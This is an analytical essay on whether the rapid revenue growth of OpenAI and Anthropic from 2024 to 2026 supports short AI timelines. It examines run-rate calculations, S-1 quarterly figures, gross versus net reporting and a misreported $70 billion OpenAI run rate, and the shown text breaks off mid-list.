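# AI revenue growth and adoption rates as evidence for short timelines

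## The argument and the terms it uses

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earn their money by selling access to large AI models. Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription, while many businesses pay by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, whereas a technology company with over $1 billion in sales very rarely even doubles its revenue in a year. You and Bye write for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. A number of forecasters now treat this growth as evidence that AI able to transform the whole economy is only years away.

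The argument runs like this:

1. Customers pay for AI because it does useful work for them.
2. The total they pay is multiplying every year.
3. At that pace the total will soon reach a size that only very capable AI could earn.
4. So very capable AI is probably near.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which makes two claims. The first is that revenue will keep growing at its current pace, although growth in nearly every earlier industry slowed as the industry got bigger. The second is that only very capable AI could earn that much, although a fairly modest product can bring in a lot of money if everybody buys it. Some critics add that the reasoning is circular, because nobody would forecast that much revenue without already expecting very capable AI.

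Adoption figures measure how many people and firms use AI and how heavily they use it. They bear on the same steps of the argument as revenue figures do, because revenue is the number of paying customers times the average amount each pays. Revenue growth from existing customers spending more may mean something different from growth from new customers.

### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version, the forecaster extends the revenue curve until it crosses some threshold and takes the crossing as the date when very capable AI arrives. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes extrapolating AI revenue until it makes up most of world GDP, the total value of what the world's economies produce in a year. At the growth rate of the time, that would happen around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, did not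 adopt that date as its forecast. It conceded that there was "something silly" about the exercise, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off, but it gave the method some weight, reasoning that AI could in principle do everything. You and Bye make a similar calculation, get about six years, and call it very naive.

Fortune (2026) reported how Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, decided whether to plan for such growth. He reasoned that a data center takes one to two years to build and reserve, and that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could pass $1 trillion by the time a new order was ready. Amodei will not order on that scale because if he did and revenue came to "even $800 billion", he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

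The weak version of the argument, which gives no date, is that fast growth makes short timelines more plausible, and that each further year of it makes them more plausible still. You and Bye write that either growth at the frontier companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, will slow within about six years, or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. Hardly anyone could object to that claim as it stands, but people disagree about how much to change their minds after each year without a slowdown. You and Bye had thought it natural to expect growth to ease as the companies got bigger, and they call its acceleration in 2026 astonishing.

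The writer Stefan Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so the burden of proof lies with those who predict a slowdown. This seems too strong. Growth in other industries has slowed so often that a skeptic can predict a slowdown from that record, without a special theory of AI.

### Timelines and milestones

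A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability distribution rather than a single date. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a roughly 30% chance that it would happen within ten. People commonly call a timeline short if it is between one and about ten years.

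Two common milestones are transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by sharply raising the growth rate of output. AGI would match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Because the first is defined by economic effects and the second by abilities, either could in principle come without the other. For instance, AGI might not transform the economy if firms were slow to use it.

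Authors differ on how capable AI must be to count as AGI. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project uses the term for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) suggests the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Erdil forecasts the automation of remote work, which is easier to tie to wages. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

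The amount of revenue that would signal "very capable AI" depends on which milestone the forecaster uses, since AI that replaced only programmers could earn far less than AI that replaced everyone who works at a desk. Forecasters who agree on the revenue curve can therefore predict different dates.

### Revenue, growth and the log scale

A firm with $1 million in annual revenue that triples every year will earn $3 million after one year, $9 million after two and $729 million after six. This is exponential growth, in which revenue is multiplied each year by a fixed number called the growth factor, here 3. If the firm instead grew linearly, adding $2 million every year, it would also earn $3 million after one year but only $13 million after six.

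On an ordinary chart, the tripling firm's line stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply. On a log scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced and the same firm's line is straight. A steeper line means a higher growth factor. The line bends when growth slows, and people who follow AI revenue watch for that bend.

A straight line is also easy to extend, which can make the result look more certain than it is. If the firm had doubled each year instead of tripling, it would have reached $64 million after six years, less than a tenth as much, and would have needed about nine and a half years to reach $729 million. People who follow AI closely can misjudge such curves too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) admits that he had not fully grasped that a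 rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is the same size on a log curve as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The revenue figures are of two main kinds. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. If our tripling firm takes in $10 million in its latest month, its run rate is $120 million, but it took in only about $76 million over the past twelve months. The two figures are nearly equal for a company that hardly grows. Most of the numbers in the debate about AI are run rates, because they are the most recent figures available.

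You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion, so AI companies take in a little under $2 for every $1,000 of world output (You and Bye say about one-thousandth, which is low). AI revenue would have to triple just under six times to equal current world output, which is how such a small sector can figure in forecasts about the whole economy. The comparison is rough because a company's revenue is not the same as its contribution to GDP.

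### Progress and diffusion

AI revenue can rise because models improve or because more people start using existing models, which economists call diffusion. In You and Bye's view, both have played a key part in the growth so far, and revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

Diffusion complicates the argument because growth from it mainly shows that today's models were already worth more than their early sales suggested, and it normally slows as a market fills up. Growth from better models bears directly on how soon AGI might arrive. The two are hard to separate because a better model can find customers whom an older one could not serve, and so start a new wave of diffusion.

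In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described two fast exponentials, one in what the models can do and a second, which follows from the first, in their spread through the economy. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which individual developers and young start-ups adopt many months before a large food company does, because the large company must first complete legal and security reviews and then set it up for its staff. Patel was unconvinced and argued that people blame slow diffusion for what are really gaps in ability. He said that an AI that worked like a capable human would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, since it could read the firm's whole message history in minutes, and firms hire new employees all the time.

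### Why forecasters turned to revenue

The obvious way to track AI progress is with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. One problem is that once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, their scores can rise very little, however much the models improve. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026.

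Developers can also train models specifically for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who observes that companies spend billions of dollars paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers for these abilities. A high score may therefore reflect how well a company prepared its model for one kind of question more than how well the model would do an ordinary job.

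No one knows which benchmark score would amount to AGI, either. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, avoids a fixed maximum score by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's August forecast, that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Erdil objects more broadly that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. He thinks people are really extrapolating a feeling of how impressive the models are.

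Revenue looks better on these counts. A customer who pays for a model every month has usually tried it on real work, including the complications that test designers leave out. One can also judge how far AI revenue has to grow by comparing it with the wages of the workers whom AI might replace, or with world output. Schubert adds that using revenue requires less theory than earlier methods did. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, for instance, estimated the date of transformative AI by comparing the computing power used in training with that of the human brain, and its answers moved by decades depending on which biological comparison one chose. Schubert responds to the objection that AI revenue is hype by arguing that talk of bubbles is a stronger objection to share prices and investment than to what people spend on a product they use daily.

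Skeptics also use revenue as a measure of AI capability. Patel argued in December 2025 that AGI had not arrived, because customers would be spending trillions of dollars a year on models that matched human knowledge workers, and actual spending was far lower.

Like the AI Futures Project, I would not conclude that revenue avoids the problems of benchmarks. The project notes that the revenue threshold for AGI is also unclear, and that revenue trends change all the time. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists influences on revenue that have little to do with AI ability, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to serving customers and the margin it charges. The update uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, along with time horizons and coding uplift, the speedup AI gives a company's own engineers. It gives uplift the most weight because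 the project has a clearer idea of what value uplift would have to reach.

### Who argues what

Epoch AI supplies much of the data, but its writers do not all draw the same conclusion from it. You and Bye treat each quarter of rapid growth as important evidence about where AI is heading. Erdil thought revenue was probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate, but he expected growth to slow, so he used it to argue for timelines of decades.

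The AI Futures Project leans toward short timelines and treats revenue as secondary evidence. Thomas Larsen, a researcher there, takes seriously a version of the argument based only on Anthropic's growth, but doubts that the growth will last. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has roughly estimated how much revenue would correspond to AI making up a fifth of the US economy, and concludes only that quite short timelines are plausible. Todd has compared past forecasts with what happened, and finds that most forecasters' predictions were too low.

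Other critics reject the extrapolation itself. In a reply to Schubert's essay, Yarrow Bouchard points out that if we extrapolated the speed of a car pulling away from a stop, it would eventually pass the speed of light. Nobody expects this, because we know what makes a car accelerate and what will stop it. Bouchard wants a similar causal explanation of AI revenue growth, and thinks that the growth so far fits an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products, as well as it fits approaching AGI. Josh You replied that Anthropic's growth does not prove that transformative AI is imminent but is "strongly suggestive", and that the models are still going to improve. Continued improvement could be the cause Bouchard asks for, but we can't tell from revenue data whether it will last long enough, because that depends on the technology.

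Forecasters with short timelines also use evidence other than revenue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts in November. The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

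## What frontier AI companies have earned, 2022 to 2026

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $2.1 billion a year. You and Bye put it at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In 2026 it grew by a factor of 3.5 in a little over seven months, which would be 7.5 over a full year at the same pace. You and Bye combine the two companies because Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it, so Anthropic's growth alone would exaggerate the industry's growth.

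The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally because the exact dates and amounts are uncertain, but figures from the autumn also suggest that growth slowed.

### The record for each company

Much better figures for Anthropic appeared on October 26, 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that reviews such documents before a company sells shares to the public. It covered results up to June, and an amendment on November 2, Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) reports the third-quarter figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited.

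Anthropic went public on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed the first day 17% above the IPO price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). As a listed company, Anthropic will now have to publish its results every quarter.

OpenAI plans to list in 2027 but is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks. The most solid is its audited revenue for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from a Bloomberg report, based on one anonymous source, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The autumn run rates come from Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating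 after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

Anthropic announced several of its earlier run rates itself, including one when it raised money in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* give others. The latest figure, for October 2026, is an outside estimate from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic left the space for its own October run rate blank in the November 2 amendment.

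| Company | Date or period | Revenue | Kind | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Start of 2024 | $2.1B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| Both | Start of 2025 | $6.5B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| Both | Start of 2026 | $30B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| Both | August 2026 | $105B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| OpenAI | 2022, full year | $0.028B | Recognized | You and Bye |
| OpenAI | 2023 | $1B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
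| OpenAI | August 2025 | $13B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| OpenAI | 2025, full year | $13.07B | Recognized | capefearadvisors |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10B | Recognized (leaked) | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | About $50B | Run-rate | Forlini |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | About $50B | Run-rate | Forlini |
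| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1B | Run-rate | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | $4B | Run-rate | The Next Web |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Over $5B | Run-rate | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 2025, full year | $4.6B | Recognized | Sacra |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | January–March 2026 | $4.7B | Recognized | Sacra |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $47B | Run-rate | AllMind AI |
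| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $11.6B | Recognized | Rijo |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | $65B | Run-rate | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0B | Recognized | Rijo |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | About $80B (estimate) | Run-rate | Sacra |

Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked only half that much revenue during the year. The two measures are still consistent, since four times its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it announced in the middle of that quarter. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share.

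Revenue is also a long way from profit. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 to earn its $13 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. (Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable.)

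Anthropic's revenue, at least, seems unlikely to come mainly from selling computing power below cost. Sacra calculates that the company's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure, which includes more than the cost of serving customers.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and others correctly reported this as a slowdown. The accounts also allow a comparison with the fourth quarter of 2025, when Anthropic booked $2.04 billion ($4.585 billion for the full year minus $2.545 billion for the first nine months).

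| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Increase in dollars | Growth on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38B | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04B | $0.66B | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73B | $2.69B | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56B | $6.82B | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96B | $5.40B | 47% |

Anthropic grew almost exactly as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as it had at the end of 2025, when it was about an eighth of the size. The two quarters in between were unusual, with revenue more than doubling in each. In dollars, the quarterly increase shrank in the third quarter, whereas under exponential growth it would have kept getting bigger. Price cuts explain little of this. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, and without them growth would still have been only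 about 52%.

How fast Anthropic is growing "now" depends heavily on the interval:

- Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier.
- Growth of 47% a quarter, if it continued, would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year.
- The run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, and that pace would multiply it by only about 2.3 in a year.

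A forecaster could extrapolate from any of these growth rates and accurately describe it as Anthropic's recent growth rate. Starting from $80 billion, the company would reach $1 trillion in about one year at the fastest rate and about three years at the slowest.

The numbers differ mainly because they cover different months. The year-on-year comparison includes the whole surge of early 2026. The quarterly one compares average sales in July to September with the average for April to June, so it includes growth during May and June. The run-rate comparison starts at the end of July, after the surge.

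The latest interval gives the lowest yearly growth factor, and if growth is slowing, it is also the best guide to the present. But it rests on the weakest data, a press report for July and an outside estimate for October. If the October run rate had been $90 billion instead of $80 billion, the yearly factor would be 3.7. I would still put some weight on this interval, because the run rate was rising faster before it. It rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, a factor of roughly four to six a year, depending on the exact date in May.

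In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the quarter's growth "not good" but thinks it will probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. He blames the slowdown on a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. The October estimate gives little sign of a recovery, although it covers only the first month of the fourth quarter.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

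On November 10, OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times described OpenAI's business as showing signs of accelerating just as Anthropic's growth was slowing. In early December, however, reports put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

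The December reports rely on a single Wall Street Journal article that cited anonymous sources. Forlini's article in Fortune and Landymore's (2026) *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, on the website Futurism, both summarize it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from enterprise customers (businesses and other organizations) had doubled in the third quarter. That doubling came before the flat period, so it doesn't contradict the Journal's report.

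The November and December figures don't contradict each other either. OpenAI grew quickly until the end of September, which raised its third-quarter total, and then stalled. If its run rate stays at $50 billion through December, it will book about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, even though the business had not grown since September. Anyone who followed only the quarterly accounts would notice the stall several months late, which is a good reason to watch run rates even though they are loose measures.

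However, two flat months are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI had already had a slower period in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described the third quarter as a rebound from it.

Anthropic's estimated run rate of $80 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion added up to about $130 billion at the end of October, compared with $105 billion in August. Growth at that pace would multiply revenue by between two and three in a year, far below the factor of 7.5 for the first part of 2026. But even if neither company grew in November and December, the combined run rate would end the year at 4.3 times its starting level, close to the factor of 4.7 for 2025. A severe slowdown in the autumn would therefore have little effect on the annual comparison.

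### Who pays

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who paid by usage, and the other $6.9 billion from subscriptions. A usage customer's bill can rise without any new users, because an AI agent working through a long task may call the model many times. The bill can also fall quickly. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst describes the revenue as repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Speaking before the S-1 appeared, the same analyst put the enterprise share of revenue at roughly 80%, which is not the same measure as the usage share because businesses buy subscriptions too.

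Anthropic earned most of its revenue from large customers. In the twelve months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the remaining 26%, or roughly $230 each. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers had paid over $1 million and about 250 had paid over $10 million.

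Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none exceeded 10%. Their share seems to be falling. It was 21% in the third quarter, which implies under 30% in the first half if the same five companies were the largest throughout. Anthropic's growth therefore depends less on a few customers than it did, but losing one of the five could still cost it several percent of its revenue.

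Some customers switch providers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, and it would lose that revenue if it fully enforced them.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in the prospectus. This measure compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, and it usually counts customers who left as paying nothing. Anthropic's existing customers were therefore paying about nine times as much as before. Total revenue in the third quarter had grown about twelvefold over the year. If the retention figure covers all customers on a comparable basis, roughly 70% of the growth came from existing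 customers and the rest from new ones.

This counts against the idea that Anthropic grew mainly by signing up new customers. It is weaker evidence that better models drove the growth, because diffusion within a customer's organization can also raise spending. A bank that let one team try Claude in 2025 and gave it to every department in 2026 might easily pay nine times as much for a model that had hardly changed.

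OpenAI has disclosed less about its customers. Its president said in November that most of its revenue now comes from enterprise sales (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), a change for a company that became famous for a consumer chatbot. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced in February, had a run rate of $1 billion in August, about a fortieth of the company's total.

OpenAI's statements suggest that businesses also drove its growth in the third quarter. If enterprise sales made up just over half of a $50 billion run rate and had doubled during the quarter, they added at least $12 billion to the run rate. Recognized revenue rose by a little over $3 billion from the second quarter to the third, or about $13 billion at an annual rate. The two increases match only approximately, but they imply little growth in consumer subscriptions.

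### The rest of the market

Estimates for the whole industry are much rougher. You and Bye's figure of nearly $200 billion a year comes from Exponential View, a research firm and newsletter, which had put the total at about $175 billion in June 2026. The estimate counts money only once even if it passes through several companies, as when a law firm pays for a contract-review tool and its maker pays Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, at a combined $105 billion a year in August, accounted for a little over half of the total.

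Very little of the other half went to companies that specialize in developing models. You and Bye found that every other such company, including the Chinese labs, France's Mistral, and xAI before SpaceX acquired it, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Most of that half must therefore have gone to big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and to firms that build products on other companies' models.

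Google's and Microsoft's AI revenue is hard to measure because they sell much of their AI within other products. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine, office software and Android phones. An estimate of its AI revenue then depends on how much of an office subscription one credits to Gemini, and reasonable people could choose very different shares.

Both companies also earn money by renting computing power to AI developers, and this income should not count as customers' spending on AI. According to capefearadvisors, close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft. That is more than OpenAI received from all its customers that year, so investors must have paid for part of it. An industry total that included such payments would partly measure how much investors had put in.

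Chinese developers' revenue understates how much people use their models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so other companies can sell access to them. The US firm Fireworks offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 to its own customers, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. If more customers moved to cheap open-weight models, revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic could slow while AI use kept growing.

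## How run-rate and bookings figures are made, and how far they can be trusted

Accounting rules do not define a run rate, so each company chooses how to calculate its own. Forlini notes that a company may annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her which it uses. Anthropic's method is better known because a person familiar with it described it to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes her description on his blog.

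### How Anthropic builds its run rate

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, and multiply by 13.
2. Take one month of subscription income, and multiply by 12.
3. Add the two results.

A 28-day period always contains four weekends, when offices use less AI, and thirteen such periods make 364 days, almost a full year. With calendar months, usage-based sales would be 11% higher in a 31-day month than in a 28-day February even if customers used the same amount each day.

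Suppose a firm sells $100 million of usage in 28 days and collects $30 million a month in subscriptions. Its run rate is thirteen times the usage sales plus twelve times the subscriptions, or $1.66 billion. Then a few customers rush to finish large projects, and usage sales rise to $130 million for four weeks before falling back. The run rate for those four weeks is $2.05 billion. The firm has taken in $30 million more than usual, but its run rate has risen by $390 million, because the calculation treats the extra spending as if it would continue all year.

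A customer's mistake can inflate a run rate. Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous consultant's story that one client spent half a billion dollars in a month because it had set no usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. He calculates that this bill would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, which was $47 billion in May 2026. Usage brings in 79% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company is more exposed to such swings than a software company that relies on subscriptions.

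Run rates are less reliable when they are based on shorter periods. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that advertising in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, an annual day of online sales. The run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A run rate of $3 billion means about $8.2 million a day, and $2 billion means about $5.5 million. If the new figure scales up Cyber Monday alone, less than $3 million of extra advertising on one of the best days of the year for selling ads added $1 billion to the run rate.

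Growth alone puts a run rate above the past year's revenue, even without any unusual month. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* a year, the run rate is *g* × ln(*g*) / (*g* − 1) times the past year's revenue, where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio is about 1.05 for a company growing 10% a year, 1.4 for one that doubles, and 2.5 for one that grows ninefold.

Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion. Growth at a constant percentage rate would have produced about $3.6 billion in revenue for the year. Its actual revenue was $4.6 billion, because the run rate grew faster in percentage terms early in the year and had reached $4 billion by July.

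董 (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, treats such gaps as a sign that run rates are badly inflated. Its other example is OpenAI, which in October expected to book about $35 billion for 2026 but to end the year with a run rate of $70 billion. But any company that grows five- or sixfold in a year should end it with a run rate roughly twice its revenue for that year, even if its figures are honest.

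The same article reports a better objection from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. He compares focusing on run rates to reading a kindergartner's report card. He thinks investors should ask how much these companies will eventually have to sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion. That is the right question for someone buying shares, but it does not help a forecaster judge how fast AI spending is growing.

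### Announced figures against the accounts

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its run rate had passed $30 billion, Ed Zitron was, in Willison's words, "extremely skeptical". Others dismissed the company's figures just because Anthropic was the source. Willison replied that Anthropic had included its run rates in its fundraising announcements, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He added that Anthropic was even less likely to lie because its prospectus would soon reveal the real numbers.

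The prospectus has since made it possible to check run-rate figures against quarterly revenue. If a company grows steadily through a quarter, its run rate in the middle of the quarter should be roughly four times its revenue for that quarter. Run rates from earlier in the quarter should be lower, and later ones higher.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue times four | Run rates announced or reported |
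| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | $5.5B | $4B in July, over $5B in August |
| October–December 2025 | $8.2B | $9B at the end of December |
| January–March 2026 | $18.9B | $14B on February 12, over $30B on April 6 |
| April–June 2026 | $46.2B | $47B in May |
| July–September 2026 | $67.8B | $65B at the end of July |

The run-rate figures fit the quarterly revenue well. Annualized revenue averaged $18.9 billion in the first quarter and $46.2 billion in the second, and steady percentage growth between the two would have put the run rate at $29.6 billion when the first quarter ended. The $30 billion figure that Zitron doubted came just after that. The February figure looks too low, if anything, although sales sped up so much in March that the quarter's average would have been higher than the run rate in the middle of the quarter. Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter was also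 slightly low. Bloomberg had reported that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and it booked $11.6 billion.

So Willison was right that Anthropic's announced run rates were not invented. But his argument applies only to what a company tells investors, and many of the figures in circulation come from anonymous sources. His argument also doesn't rule out a true figure based on an unusually good month. The accounts for 2026 are unaudited, and a match between run rates and revenue can't show whether customers will keep spending.

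Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, which comes from a press report, implies sales of about $5.5 billion during that month. That leaves $11.4 billion of third-quarter sales for August and September, a run rate of only about $68 billion. If the July figure is right, the company's sales must have hardly grown in late summer.

The figures then seem to have jumped. Anthropic eventually published its own run rate of $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). This is presumably for the end of October, the date left blank in the November 2 amendment, and is close to Sacra's estimate of $80 billion. Ehsan describes a startling surge in a single month but also notes a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

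The run-rate was flat in August and September and then jumped by nearly a fifth in October, whereas a line drawn from July to October would show a gentle rise. The jump gives some support to Mowshowitz's guess that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter, but it could also be one busy month multiplied by 13. The fourth-quarter accounts should show which explanation is right, because a single busy month will count only once in them.

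### Gross and net reporting

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which they already pay for computing. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model this way and the cloud company keeps $20. The model's developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under gross reporting, or $80 of revenue under net reporting. Its profit is the same either way.

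Anthropic reports revenue gross, while OpenAI reports it net on certain partner sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal or the agent in the sale. The principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

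Net reporting would have a fairly small effect on Anthropic's revenue, which a source familiar with its finances told Axios would fall by about 6–10%. In August, when Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, that would have narrowed the gap from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion. Anthropic would also still have been ahead in April, when The Information noticed that it had overtaken OpenAI by $30 billion to an implied $24 billion, because its run rate would have been at least $27 billion.

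The choice between gross and net revenue matters even less for a forecast, because both grow by the same factor as long as a company sticks to one method and the clouds' share of its sales stays about the same. A company whose revenue quadruples every year grows enough to cover a 10% difference in about four weeks. The choice does cause errors when somebody compares a gross figure with a net one and mistakes the difference for growth.

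### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's run rate had reportedly passed $40 billion. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that it was nearing $70 billion and had grown more than 70% since the start of July, and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. Other outlets repeated the $70 billion figure, and for nine days OpenAI seemed to have caught up with Anthropic.

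On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Technology shares fell that day, partly because of the lower number. Axios corrected its report within hours. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the earlier $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it directly with Anthropic's.

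Reporters disagreed about who had done the grossing up. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects the competing versions:

- The Financial Times attributed the figure to OpenAI's investors, who were trying to produce a comparison with Anthropic.
- A source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI.
- Reuters wrote that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event.
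- The Information traced it to a single investor, who made an estimate after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

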